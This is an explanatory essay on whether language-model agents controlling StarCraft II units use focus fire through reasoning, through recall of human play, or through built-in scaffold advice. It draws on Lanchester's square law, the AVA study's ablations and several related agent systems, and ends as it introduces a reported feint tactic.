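# Focus fire in language-model agents: strategy or imitation of human play?

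## What is focus fire, and what would make it a strategy?

Focus fire is a tactic in battle games in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then all turn to the next one. Players of StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game, have been teaching it to each other since the game came out. More recently, researchers have let language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, command the units, and some of these models use focus fire too. In *AVA*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the decisions of such models as "human-aligned".

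Researchers sometimes call the tactic emergent, which usually means only that nobody explicitly trained or told the model to do it. A model can meet that standard by repeating what it has read in a strategy guide. Calling the tactic emergent therefore doesn't tell us whether the model worked out that concentrating its attacks would win this battle or did so because people who write about games recommend it.

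### The game and the agents that play it

In a full game of StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, puts up buildings and raises an army in real time, and tries to destroy the opponent. Players call the economic side macromanagement. Micromanagement, or micro, is the moment-to-moment control of individual units in a battle, such as which ones move, which retreat and which targets they shoot. Focus fire is a form of micro, as is kiting, in which ranged units back away from a pursuer and shoot between steps.

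Much of the research on micro uses small fixed battles instead of the full game. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of fourteen such battles, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*. A separate learning agent controls each unit and sees only its immediate surroundings, and the enemy army is controlled by the game's scripted AI. Some battles are even, such as two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, while others give the enemy extra units, such as five Marines against six. *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on a revised version of the benchmark, also lists "micro-trick" battles that need one particular manoeuvre, such as three Stalkers kiting five Zealots. The designers chose all these battles so that winning requires one or more micro techniques, so an agent that wins by focusing its fire is doing roughly what they designed the benchmark to elicit.

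SMAC's agents learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several controlled units improve by trial and error from a reward signal. The agents are rewarded by default for dealing damage, killing enemy units and winning. When a MARL agent ends up focusing its fire, it almost certainly does so because focusing earned more reward over many practice battles.

Language models usually get no such practice. A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next; a vision-language model also takes images as input. To turn either into an agent, researchers connect it to an environment so that its text output becomes actions. For example, the model writes that unit 2 attacks enemy 5, and a program passes the order to the game. The prompts, memory, retrieved documents and processing steps around the model make up the scaffold. Researchers call an agent's play zero-shot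 when the model has had no training on the task itself. Even then, the model's training text probably included material about StarCraft, because guides, wikis and forum threads about the game have been on the open web for years.

### Three against three

Focus fire works because a damaged unit in StarCraft shoots just as hard as a healthy one, so only killing it reduces the enemy's firepower. Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)*, a page in the players' own encyclopedia, gives the example of two damaged Stalkers, which deal more damage than one untouched Stalker and one dead one.

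Suppose three units fight three identical ones. Each unit has 45 health and deals 9 damage per volley, both sides fire at the same time, and no unit moves. One side puts all its shots into one enemy at a time, while the other spreads its shots as evenly as it can.

| After volley | Health of the focusing side | Health of the spreading side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36, 36, 36 | 18, 45, 45 |
| 2 | 27, 27, 27 | 0, 45, 45 |
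| 3 | 18, 18, 27 | 0, 18, 45 |
| 4 | 9, 18, 18 | 0, 0, 45 |
| 5 | 9, 9, 18 | 0, 0, 18 |
| 6 | 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The focusing side wins in six volleys with all three units alive at 9 health each. It starts no stronger than its opponent but takes fewer shots: three in each of the first two volleys, two in each of the next two, and one in each of the last two. Those twelve shots do 108 damage, out of the 135 it could take.

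A side gains by focusing its fire when its opponent spreads its fire. If both sides spread their fire, each of the six units loses 9 health per volley and all of them die at volley five, while if both sides focus, they still destroy each other, but not until volley ten.

The winning team still wastes damage, because a target with 45 health needs five shots and gets six. Players call the 9 extra damage per kill overkill. If the team sends the spare shot at the next enemy, the battle ends a volley sooner, with 36 health left across the team instead of 27. *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), an early study of reinforcement learning on StarCraft battles, also recommends focusing fire when fifteen Marines face sixteen, but spreading the surplus once a target has enough shots coming to kill it. In its battle between Wraiths, flying units with 120 health and 20 damage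 per hit, a seventh hit on the same target is wasted because six are enough to kill it.

*Combat Models for RTS Games* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2016) calls this simplified fight an attrition game, in which nobody moves, each unit picks a target, and all the damage lands at once. Small cases are easy to solve by hand, but finding the best strategy in general is PSPACE-hard, a result the paper cites from earlier work. No known method for such problems stays fast as the armies grow, so "focus, but avoid overkill" is a rule of thumb rather than an exact solution.

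### Lanchester's square law

The general argument for concentration is older than computer games. Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, modelled two forces whose members shoot aimed fire at one another. In the modern notation of MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, R and G are the numbers of red and green units still fighting, and r and g are the numbers of enemies that one red or one green unit destroys per unit of time. Then

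dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

so each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are still shooting. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

for the whole battle. If that quantity is positive at the start, only green can ever reach zero, and red wins. The strength of a force is the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Doubling the effectiveness doubles the strength, while doubling the number quadruples it.

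In Lanchester's own example, 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 1,000 equally good Reds, but meet them 500 at a time. Blue has 866 men left after the first fight (the square root of 1,000² − 500²) and 707 after the second, so it destroys an army of equal size and loses 293 men. In MacKay's example, Red has twice as many units as Green, but each Green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength exceeds Green's by 4 to 3, so Red wins if all the units fight at once. If Green instead fights one half of Red's units and then the other, Green wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left.

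All of this assumes aimed fire. Lanchester found that when guns fire on an area rather than at individual targets, a force's strength grows only in proportion to its numbers, and concentration itself gives no advantage.

The square law is about how many units each side brings to bear. It has no term for which enemy each unit shoots, so it doesn't quite prove that focus fire works. In the three-against-three battle, rR² − gG² is zero, which means a draw however the two sides choose their targets. Lanchester's model also assumes that an effective hit removes a man at once. StarCraft units can keep fighting while damaged, so a side that spreads its fire can deal a great deal of damage before it removes anyone. The law and the tactic do share a compounding effect, because an enemy that dies early fires no more shots, which keeps more of the other side shooting and brings the next kill sooner.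 When Uriarte and Ontañón adapted the law to StarCraft, they had to add a separate target-selection policy to work out which units survived.

The law also leaves out things that matter in a game. It treats armies as continuous quantities, so it can't account for overkill, and it ignores walking time and terrain. It assumes that every unit can hit every enemy, which is false when one side has aircraft and some of the other side's units can't shoot upwards. Lanchester himself warned that a law based on averages does not hold rigidly for small numbers, and that caution applies to a fight of three against three. MacKay reports a rather poor fit to detailed data from real battles, and Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in *Air Power Review*, argue from several air campaigns that air combat does not follow the law at all. For StarCraft, the law supports concentrating fire as a good default where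 units can reach the target and the target takes several hits to kill.

### Four ways to end up shooting at the same enemy

Suppose, then, that a language-model agent has three units and all three fire at one enemy. Quite different processes would produce that picture.

The tactic may have come from the scaffold. If the prompt or a retrieved document contains advice to concentrate on weak enemies, or a processing step gives the model a single priority target, then the tactic is *supplied*, and most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the scaffold. Researchers can check this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. A supplied tactic should disappear when researchers remove the advice, and the agent should follow the new version when they reverse it.

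A *recalled* tactic survives that ablation because it comes from the model's training text. The model focuses because the scene resembles scenes that people describe with the words "focus fire". This behaviour should weaken if the units have invented names and nothing on the screen looks like StarCraft, and it should persist even when focusing becomes a bad choice. In the worked example, cutting each unit's health from 45 to 9 makes focusing a bad choice, because one shot now kills and a side that focuses wastes two of its three shots. An agent relying on recall alone would probably keep focusing and lose.

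A *reasoned* tactic is one the agent chooses because of its consequences in this battle. The agent changes the tactic when the consequences change, but not when only the names do. For example, an agent that focuses its fire when targets have 45 health would spread its fire when they have 9.

The last explanation, a *common cause*, is about agreement and says nothing on where the tactic came from. It matters when several agents each control one unit. Anyone who watches them converge on a target will be inclined to say that they are coordinating. But they may be copies of the same model, with the same prompt, looking at the same screen, on which one enemy has the shortest health bar. Each would have picked that enemy if it had been alone. Agreement of this sort should break up once the agents get different views, or once all the enemies have equal health and the cue is gone. And if an experimenter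 forces one agent onto another target, the rest should carry on as before, whereas agents that respond to their teammates would adjust. (A single model that gives orders to all three units raises no such puzzle, since one decision covers them all.)

Several of these explanations can apply to the same agent. It might take "attack weak enemies first" from its prompt, recall that players do this with the whole group, and then calculate for itself when enough shots are headed for the target and the remaining units should switch to another. In such a case, it makes more sense to ask which part of the behaviour each explanation accounts for than which explanation is true. An ordinary battle, where focusing fire is the right choice, doesn't help answer this because every explanation predicts the same shots.

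### What the word "reasoned" commits anyone to

This definition of "reasoned" borrows from work on agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese were on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learned this, it would start going left if it was after the cheese. The paper contrasts the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and that would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. One well-aimed volley in one standard battle could come from either kind of system, because it doesn't show whether the model would aim differently if its shots had different effects.

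Kenton and colleagues describe a complication that also applies to recalled tactics. If someone turns a heater into a cooler, the thermostat attached to it will not adapt, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent therefore depends on whether one includes the process that made it. (*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) considers only the device and does not count it as an agent.) Similarly, players recommend focus fire because of what it does to enemy armies, and their guides would give different advice under different rules. The players are sensitive to the tactic's consequences, but a model that merely recalls the tactic has only their advice and cannot revise it.

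Psychologists have long used a test of the same form to tell goal-directed action from habit. An animal learns to press a lever for food. Then the experimenter either makes the food worthless to the animal by letting it eat its fill, or hands out the food whether or not the animal presses. An animal that was pressing to get the food now presses less, while one that was pressing out of habit continues. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review article, bases its definition of goal-directed behaviour on these two procedures. In a battle game, an experimenter could similarly change what counts as winning or what shooting accomplishes.

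The test can mislead when an agent fails to adapt. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) taught students to press keys for money and then turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Students who kept pressing for that reward seemed to be acting out of habit. But in an unplanned analysis of the 107 participants, this behaviour was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change. They may well have been pursuing the wrong goal rather than acting out of habit. A language-model agent that keeps focusing fire after a rule change may likewise have missed the new rule, or understood it and miscalculated. Its failure to adapt is evidence of recall only after researchers have ruled out both explanations.

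None of this shows whether a model understands the battle or is conscious of anything. Three shooters can assign their shots among three targets in only 27 ways per volley, so a short script could simulate the battle after each assignment, pick the best, and pass any test of sensitivity to consequences in this game. Its targeting would count as reasoned, but few people would say that it understood the battle.

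### Learning a tactic and using it with judgement

Human players can recall a tactic and still reason about it. They do not have to invent focus fire, because other players explain it to them. In *Game Guide*, a page of tips on Blizzard's site, Nebu calls it "an ideal tactic" in general but warns that units unable to reach the chosen target easily should shoot the nearest enemy, so that they keep contributing.

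In *focus fire*, a forum thread from August 2010, players who already knew the tactic by name were working out when it stops helping. One had set out to show how useful it is. He put ten units against ten identical ones, for four types of unit, and found that focusing with the entire force did harm in almost every case. Projectiles already in the air overkilled the target, and units wasted shooting time walking into range. Others replied that focusing works better with small groups than with the whole army. One suggested finding out how many shots it takes to kill a given enemy and assigning only that many units. Another distrusted the test because in a real game both sides keep moving their units, so the situations on the test map never come up.

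A language model could in principle do the same. It could recall focus fire as a candidate, then check the numbers to decide whether to use it. By the definition above, that choice would be reasoned wherever the idea came from, because the model would choose differently if the consequences were different.

The thread also makes this harder to test, because it shows that public text contains the exceptions to focus fire along with the rule. An agent that stops focusing fire when half its units can't reach the target may have worked out that exception or may have read it. A counterfactual scenario, meaning a test that changes the rules or numbers so that the familiar tactic is no longer the best one, is therefore most informative when no guide or forum is likely to have discussed the change.

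## What did the AVA study claim, and how much of the tactic was built in?

AVA, the Attentive VLM Agent, is a scaffold that lets a general-purpose vision-language model fight small StarCraft II battles. Nobody trained the model on these battles. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Ma and colleagues nevertheless reported "emergent tactical behaviors like focus-fire targeting and formation control", which in their view closely resemble the strategies of professional players. (Formation control means arranging the units, for instance spreading them out so that one explosion can't hit them all.)

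Nothing in the paper contradicts the claim if "emergent" only means "not explicitly trained". But the paper's example of output from AVA's planning step is a plan named "Focus Fire", which tells all units to attack the same target. How much credit the model deserves depends on how the tactic got into the plan.

### How the claim changed

The paper appeared under the same title in the conference publication Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Ma and colleagues now present it mainly as a benchmark, AVACraft, the set of battles in which they had tested the agent. The new abstract also differs in substance from the earlier one.

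| | May 2025 abstract | July 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Main contribution | AVA, an agent with three components | AVACraft, a benchmark with 21 scenarios |
| Language models against MARL | "comparable performance" without the training | "superior zero-shot performance" |
| Likeness to human play | emergent focus fire and formation control that resemble professional play | "human-aligned decision processes" |

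The later abstract does not mention focus fire or use the word "emergent". This omission is not a retraction, since a paper about a benchmark has less reason to highlight one agent's tactics. But anyone who cites the study for emergent focus fire is citing the earlier version's abstract.

Ma and colleagues make the claim most fully in what appears to be an older draft, where they call the system VLM-Attention. They list focus fire among the skills that the agents develop "without explicit programming". Their example is a battle of three Marines against three, in which the agents consistently pick out low-health enemies and kill them. The worked example has the same matchup and the same 45 health per unit, but real Marines can also move.

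In the draft, Ma and colleagues attribute the emergent skills to the model's "general understanding of tactical principles" rather than to any training on StarCraft's mechanics. That explanation is compatible with recall, since a model can learn tactical principles from what it has read about games.

### From a screenshot to orders

AVA takes two decision steps per second of play. At each step, the environment gives it a screenshot, a written description of the battle, and a list of the visible units with their types, positions and current health. The model therefore doesn't have to read health bars off the screenshot to find the weakest enemy.

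The scaffold then calls the model several times and passes the result of each call on to later ones. The first call is to a planner, which looks at the screenshot, the text and the record of earlier actions, and writes a "skill plan" with a primary tactic and some secondary ones. Next, a detection step finds the units in the image and labels each with its position and type. After that comes the priority analysis, which picks out the enemies that matter most. Ma and colleagues write it as

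U_priority = VLM_analyze(I, T, H, A, Q, S)

where I is the screenshot, T the text, H the history of actions, A the labelled units, S the skill plan, and Q a prompt that asks for a tactical analysis. The system generates Q from the skill plan. The plan thus reaches the priority analysis twice, once as S and once through the wording of the question. What comes out is a list of targets with a reason for each.

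For every unit on that list, the scaffold retrieves an entry from a database of StarCraft knowledge. The entry gives the unit's statistics, the units it is strong or weak against, and "tactical insights" about how competitive players use it. The model uses these entries and the current state of the battle to produce advice. Another component assigns each friendly unit a role, records how earlier assignments turned out, and adjusts the roles as the battle develops.

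At the end, a single procedure gives each unit an order to attack a particular enemy, move, or use a special ability, so one decision covers all the units.

A win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a battle still undecided after 300 seconds counts as a draw. AVA doesn't learn from these scores, because the model's weights stay fixed. Its tactics must have come from the model's original training or from the scaffold.

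### Where the tactic could have entered

In the short skill plan that Ma and colleagues print, the primary skill is called "Focus Fire" and described as "Concentrating damage on specific targets". Its two steps are "Select highest priority target" and "Command all units to attack the same target".

That is nearly the definition of the tactic. It leaves out only staying on the target until it dies, and it makes no exception for overkill. In a battle where AVA works from this plan, the instruction to put every unit on one enemy is already in the input when the model chooses targets. One of the printed reasons for attacking a Marine refers to "our Focus Fire strategy" and calls the Marine's health low, although it is full at 45 out of 45.

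The planner is also a call to the model, though, so the model may have supplied the tactic to itself. This depends on the planner's prompt. If the prompt lists focus fire among the available skills, the people who wrote the prompt supplied the tactic and the model only selected it. The same is true if the prompt shows the "Focus Fire" plan as an example of the format, because models often copy examples. If the prompt only asks for a plan that suits the situation, the model came up with the tactic, most likely by recalling it, since it used the players' name for it. It could also have reasoned about whether the tactic suited this battle, but the plan contains no such reasoning.

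Some signs suggest that the prompt gave the model a fixed list of skills. In the VLM-Attention draft, the captions to two different battles list nearly the same capitalized skills: Focus Fire, Formation Control, and Health Management or Shield/Health Management. In a third battle, the model's reason for attacking a Ghost, a Terran specialist, mentions "our shield management strategy". The two tactics that the May 2025 abstract calls emergent are also Focus Fire and Formation Control. However, whoever wrote the captions may have used standard terms for what they saw, so this evidence is only suggestive.

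Some of the prompts contained tactical advice. In describing role assignment, Ma and colleagues write that AVA refines its decisions through "parameterized prompt templates that encode tactical principles". They don't list the principles, so we can only guess that focus fire, an obvious candidate, is among them.

Retrieval is another possible source of the tactic, but the advice in the printed example doesn't mention concentrating fire. The system looks up the Marine and finds that it deals 9.8 damage per second and is strong against Hydralisks, Immortals and Marauders. It then advises timing the use of Stimpack, a drug that makes Marines faster, and keeping the Marine within reach of a Medivac, an aircraft that heals. This is advice for someone who commands Marines, and it would be of little use to an agent trying to kill one. Yet the Marine is in the example as a priority unit, and AVA's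 priority list is a list of targets.

Other entries may have been more relevant. The tactical insights cover what Ma and colleagues call "competitive usage patterns", and the 2026 version lists professional replays (recordings of games between top players) among the retrieval sources. Notes drawn from these games could easily include focus fire, since professionals use it all the time. Such notes would also make AVA's resemblance to professional play much less surprising, because AVA would be consulting that play as it fought.

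We can learn little from the public code about how much of the tactic was built in. The repository is the *StarCraft II Multimodal Agent Project* from CAMEL-AI, an open-source group that builds systems of cooperating language-model agents. Its documentation lists a folder for the knowledge base, a configuration file for the database and a file with the settings for calling the models, so the agent comes with a store of StarCraft knowledge. But the documentation doesn't include the prompts, so we don't know whether the planner's prompt names focus fire.

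One of CAMEL-AI's sample commands runs an agent called VLMAgentWithoutMove. If the name is accurate, the agent gives no movement orders and decides only who attacks whom, so advice about targets would matter a great deal to it.

### What the ablation measured

Ma and colleagues tested how much the scaffold contributes by switching the three main components on and off in every combination. In the test battle, five Protoss units (a Zealot, an Immortal, an Archon, a Stalker and a Phoenix) face eight different Terran units. The model in the VLM-Attention draft was GPT-4-Turbo.

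| Priority analysis | Retrieval | Role assignment | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 20% |
| off | off | on | 24% |
| off | on | off | 26% |
| on | off | off | 50% |
| off | on | on | 65% |
| on | on | off | 70% |
| on | off | on | 71% |
| on | on | on | 87% |

The same model wins one battle in five without the components and almost nine in ten with them, so most of AVA's success in this battle depends on what its designers built around the model.

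Priority analysis helps most. It is the only component that makes much difference alone, and it accounts for about 32 of the 67 points gained, averaged over every order in which the three could be added. The other two account for 17 or 18 each. But the components interact strongly, so what each one adds can differ greatly from its average. Retrieval adds 6 points to the bare model and 41 to a model that already has role assignment. (Ma and colleagues credit it with 20 to 25 percent.) Role assignment and retrieval do almost nothing separately, yet together they bring the win rate to 65 percent without priority analysis. It isn't obvious why, but perhaps knowledge about units only becomes useful once each unit has a job.

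The table can't show where focus fire came from, because it counts wins and not targets. An agent might win more often because it concentrates its attacks, or because it stops sending units after enemies they can't hit. Telling these apart would require counting how often units shared a target under each setting, and how often they stayed on it until it died. The bare model, with its 20 percent win rate, could have been focusing its fire in every battle and losing for other reasons.

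Switching off the priority analysis removes the skill plan, the labels on the units, and the separate call in which the model considers only targets. Any of these could explain the 30 points that the component adds to the bare model. A more informative experiment would keep all the calls, replace only the text of the plan with an instruction for each unit to attack the nearest enemy, and check whether AVA still focused its fire.

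### Wins and losses across twelve battles

The ablation used one of the battles in which AVA did best. Ma and colleagues tested AVA in 12 of AVACraft's 21 scenarios, where it won an average of 30.9 percent of its battles with GPT-4o and 20.4 percent with Qwen-VL.

The win rates behind the averages vary widely by scenario. In the VLM-Attention draft, the system wins about 75 percent of battles with three Marines a side and in the mixed-unit scenario, but between 0 and 10 percent in some of the harder scenarios. If both models won 75 percent of their battles in those first two scenarios, GPT-4o averaged about 22 percent across the other ten, and Qwen-VL less than 10 percent.

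This makes the 2026 abstract easy to misread. Ma and colleagues report win rates of 75 to 81 percent for vision-language models, against at most 27.1 percent for four MARL algorithms after a million training steps "in complex scenarios". The 75 to 81 percent range can't be an average over the twelve battles in the 2025 draft, but it closely matches that draft's figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-VL-Plus in the scenarios where they did well. The comparison with MARL may still be fair if both sets of numbers come from the mixed-unit battle, which the draft describes as simple in one place and complex in another. It would then cover only one battle, and because the experimenters chose the million-step limit, it wouldn't show how well MARL could do with more training.

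AVA's wins and losses show that focus fire isn't always enough to win. With three Marines a side, "command all units to attack the same target" is good advice, and AVA did well. In one of the scenarios where it almost always lost, two Stalkers attack a single Spine Crawler, a defensive structure that can't chase them. There is only one enemy, so the Stalkers focus their fire whenever they both shoot. The hard part is spreading the damage between the two Stalkers, for example by pulling back the one being hit, and a plan for choosing targets doesn't help with that.

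One reading of this is that the agent had a good default tactic and little else. Ma and colleagues instead say it failed because the models had trouble understanding space when many units crowded together, sometimes misapplied what they knew about the game, and were inconsistent from one moment to the next. Both readings could be right, since a model may choose its targets sensibly and still lose because it can't steer units well at two decisions per second.

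The inconsistency matters for focus fire because, in the draft, it includes "excessive target switching". If units all shoot at one enemy and then all switch to another before the first is dead, they are concentrating their attacks but losing much of the benefit. Ma and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

All these figures are for old models. GPT-4-Turbo came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024, so their win rates don't show how well current models could do in the same battles.

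### Three battles in close-up

Ma and colleagues claim that AVA's tactics emerged and look professional. They rely largely on three case studies, along with ratings by human experts. Each case study consists of annotated screenshots from a battle and commentary on what the agent was doing.

The first has two Colossi, tall walking machines whose beams hit everything along a line, against 64 Zerglings, which are small, fast and weak. AVA's top target was a Zergling with 5 of its 35 health left. That looks like the usual preference for weak enemies, but position mattered too, because the Zergling stood close to others that the same shot would damage. This is a sensible reason, since a weapon with area damage does best where enemies stand closest together, and a beam that hit only a Zergling with 5 health would waste most of its damage.

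AVA won none of its battles in this scenario. Its choice of target may still have been good, but these losses can't show that its targeting works, and professional players don't typically lose every battle. The commentary on the Colossi's movements also appears inconsistent. In the caption to a screenshot of the Colossi standing in a corner, Ma and colleagues praise the units for exploiting the terrain, with a long reach and little exposure to the enemy. In the text, they cite the same screenshot as an example of AVA's difficulties with exploiting terrain.

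In the second battle, eight Marines and two Siege Tanks face 35 Zerglings and four Banelings. Banelings run up to their enemies and explode, which is deadly for Marines standing close together. AVA ranked the Banelings as the main threat. It moved the Marines to a safe distance, kept them spread out, and had them concentrate their fire on the Banelings before turning to the Zerglings.

This is the clearest of the three examples of focus fire because it follows the battle through several stages and shows the agent moving from one target to the next. The order of targets also makes sense, since it depends on what Banelings do and not just on which unit has the least health. However, "spread your Marines and shoot the Banelings first" is some of the most familiar advice in StarCraft. A model could recall it from many guides, and a database of unit match-ups and competitive play would likely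 contain it. The battle is good evidence that AVA had access to this knowledge and could act on it, but it doesn't show where the knowledge came from.

The third case, the mixed-unit battle from the ablation, best supports Ma and colleagues. AVA gave its units different tasks instead of sending them all against one enemy. It sent the Zealot against a landed Viking, a Terran machine that can fly or walk, with 11 of its 125 health left. The Phoenix went after the Medivac, the Immortal took on armoured targets, and the Archon held a position.

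The game's rules determined some of this. A Phoenix's guns can only hit flying units and a Zealot can only hit ground units, so those two could never have shared a target. But the Archon could also have attacked the Viking, and AVA didn't send it. The Viking had 11 health left and would have died in a hit or two, so a player who wanted to avoid overkill would also have sent a small force and used the rest of the army elsewhere. An agent that mechanically applied the printed "Focus Fire" plan would have sent every unit that could attack the Viking.

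AVA had no training on these battles, yet it concentrated its attacks in one and divided them in another, in ways that suited the units involved. This is the study's strongest point in the model's favour, because a scripted rule such as "everyone attacks the weakest enemy" would not have adapted in this way.

It still doesn't separate the model's judgement from what the scaffold provides. The retrieval system gives the model a list of which units are good against which others, which is most of what it needs to match an Immortal with armoured enemies. The role-assignment component divides the work among the units, an idea Ma and colleagues say they took from the division of labour in human societies. So one part of the scaffold could produce concentrated fire and another could produce divided fire. The model may have chosen between them based on the state of the battle. To find out, one would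 have to rerun the battle with a few numbers changed, for instance with the Viking back at full health, and see whether the Archon joins in.

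## What have other studies of language models in battle games found?

Several other studies have put language models in charge of battles in StarCraft II and the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. They help to show whether focus fire was peculiar to AVA's scaffold. The StarCraft studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Weiyu Ma, AVA's first author, also co-wrote the papers on three of the main systems, LLM-SMAC, EvoCurr and JEV-Star.

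### Focus fire as a line of code

In *LLM-SMAC* (Deng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a Python script before the battle. The script then controls the units, with no input from the model during the fighting.

One model, DeepSeek-Coder, acts in turn as planner, coder and critic. The planner reads a description of the battle and writes a strategy as a decision tree, which lists what to do under which conditions. The coder turns the strategy into a script and runs it on a SMAC map. The critic reads the error messages, win rate and damage statistics, then decides whether to repair the code or change the plan. The cycle repeats until a script wins or the system reaches its limit.

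The paper's example is a battle with Marines, Marauders (tougher infantry) and a Medivac. The prompt gives the model each unit's health and firepower, the starting positions, and the goal of defeating the enemy and protecting its own units. The planner proposes two skills, "Focus Fire", which means attacking the closest enemy, and "Tanking", in which the Marauders use their 125 health to absorb damage. A third proposal combines the two. In the script, focus fire takes only a few lines, which pick one target and order each unit to attack it.

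This is firmer evidence of focus fire than a screenshot caption because anyone can read the rule these units follow. But the rule is crude, since the closest enemy can change as units move, and the printed lines don't keep the units on a target until it dies or calculate how many shots that will take.

The printed part of the prompt contains no advice about targets, so the model probably recalled both the tactic and its name. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' statement that they are building on the "substantial knowledge of StarCraft II" that models acquire in training. The planner also receives skills and strategies from earlier rounds, so focus fire can recur once it has appeared.

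Deng and colleagues tested each script in ten battles. On 19 of SMAC's maps they obtained scripts that won 90 to 100 percent of the time, and on the other four they found no winning script. These win rates are for scripts selected through a search. The search took 2 rounds of planning for three Marines against three, but 31 for two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side, and 35 for 27 Marines against 30.

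The battles between unequal groups of Marines allow a rough check against Lanchester's square law. All the units are equally good, so the enemy's advantage in strength is the square of the ratio of numbers.

| Marines against Marines | Enemy's advantage under the square law | Scripts' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 11 | 21% | 100% |
| 27 against 30 | 23% | 90% |
| 8 against 9 | 27% | 90% |
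| 5 against 6 | 44% | 0% |

The scripts overcame a moderate disadvantage but failed against the largest one. This is roughly what we'd expect if good micro, including good targeting, can make up for only a limited difference in strength. The result doesn't show how much focus fire contributed, because a script could also have won through retreating or positioning.

Deng and colleagues call their system closed-loop, while *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), a paper on a rival system, calls it open-loop. Both descriptions are fair. The model learns how its script did only after a battle ends, and it can't see or change anything during one. The system as a whole responds to consequences, since a losing plan leads to a new one, but the finished script can respond only in ways already written into it. A search through 35 plans can also find a good tactic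 even if the planner doesn't understand why it works.

In *EvoCurr* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one language model designs practice battles and another writes scripts to win them. If a script does well, the designer adds units, varies the enemy or tightens the time limit. If it does badly, the designer makes the battle easier. Each successful script becomes the template for the next.

The first practice battles teach "essential sub-skills", with focused fire listed first, followed by retreating and healing. A language model designs these battles before a second model writes any scripts, so a person needn't have chosen to teach focus fire. But a practice battle designed to require focus fire will favour scripts that use it, regardless of what the second model understands about the tactic.

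In the published version, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report effective micromanagement in very large late-game battles using three language models, none of which they retrained. They also added a safeguard that stops a failed attempt at a harder task from overwriting a working script. In some of their experiments, the solver trains a policy by reinforcement learning instead of writing code. Any focus fire in those runs could come mainly from the reward rather than from a language model's knowledge.

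### One model plans, another picks the targets

Commanding units live is a different task, because the model has to keep choosing as the battle changes. LLM-PySC2 (2024) is one of several interfaces that allow this, and it supports images as well as text. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two models. JEV, a fast, cheap model that selects from a list of options, gives every unit its next order, usually in about half a second. GPT-6 Astra writes one plan for each map, covering which units should absorb damage, which targets to prioritize and when ranged units should move.

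Ma and colleagues tested JEV with and without the planner on 35 maps, with three battles per map, or 105 battles for each version. JEV won 3 battles alone and 7 with the planner, a difference that could easily be luck. The share of enemy units killed also rose, from 16.5 to 37.7 percent. Luck is a less likely explanation for this increase, because the share went up on 25 maps and down on only three. The planner may not account for all of the improvement, though, since they also improved the descriptions of the options and the handling of orders between the two versions.

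The Marine battles offer the most suggestive evidence about focus fire. With three Marines a side, JEV alone lost every battle without killing an enemy, the same result as for the side that spread its fire in the worked example. With 25 a side, it killed 1.3 percent of the enemy. With the planner, it killed 66.7 and 54.7 percent, respectively. Perhaps the plan's target priorities led the units to shoot at the same enemies, but the units may instead have arrived together or executed their orders more reliably. Ma and colleagues count how often units fired, not how often they fired at the same target, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

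When a unit had a weapon ready and an enemy in range, JEV attacked in 2,629 of 2,662 decisions. It was much worse at kiting, which here means moving away from a nearby melee enemy while a weapon reloads. It did this in only 63 of the 930 decisions where it could have, and mostly went on attacking instead. This looks like a habit applied without regard to the situation, although the plan may have encouraged it. The plan that Ma and colleagues print for a large mixed battle includes the rule that ready units with a target in range normally fire.

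The units also had trouble dividing up work. JEV chooses for each unit separately, from the same description of the battle, and no unit can reserve a target. The game rejected 500 healing orders because the patient was already a target for healing. On 378 later occasions, a unit could choose between a patient it had been refused before and a different one, and it chose the refused patient 243 times. The game doesn't reject surplus shots, so if units duplicate attacks as often as they duplicate healing, the result is overkill with no error message.

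All ten wins came on six maps. The planner's best result was in that large mixed battle, with 22 units a side, where the share of enemies killed rose from 3 to 88 percent and the system won two battles out of three. The plan was to put infantry in front of the tanks and move wounded units back towards healing, so formation probably mattered at least as much as focus fire. On the map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, JEV won twice alone and once with the planner. The plan didn't help there, but one fewer win in three battles doesn't show that it did harm. All three battles used the same plan, so a poor one would have affected them all.

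A newer model didn't guarantee better micro. In battles with three Marines a side, the scripts from DeepSeek-Coder won all ten of theirs, while JEV-Star lost all three despite using GPT-6 as its planner. The comparison is loose, because JEV-Star played on SMAC-Hard, a version of the benchmark with more varied enemy tactics, and the scripts had gone through rounds of selection. But it suggests that how a system uses its model can matter more than how capable the model is.

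### The report of a feint

In *Language-Guided Multi-Agent Learning in Simulations*, Li (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a team of agents learned to feint. Some agents "pretended to retreat", and when the opponents pursued too far, the others ambushed them from the sides. Li says this tactic was "never explicitly trained".

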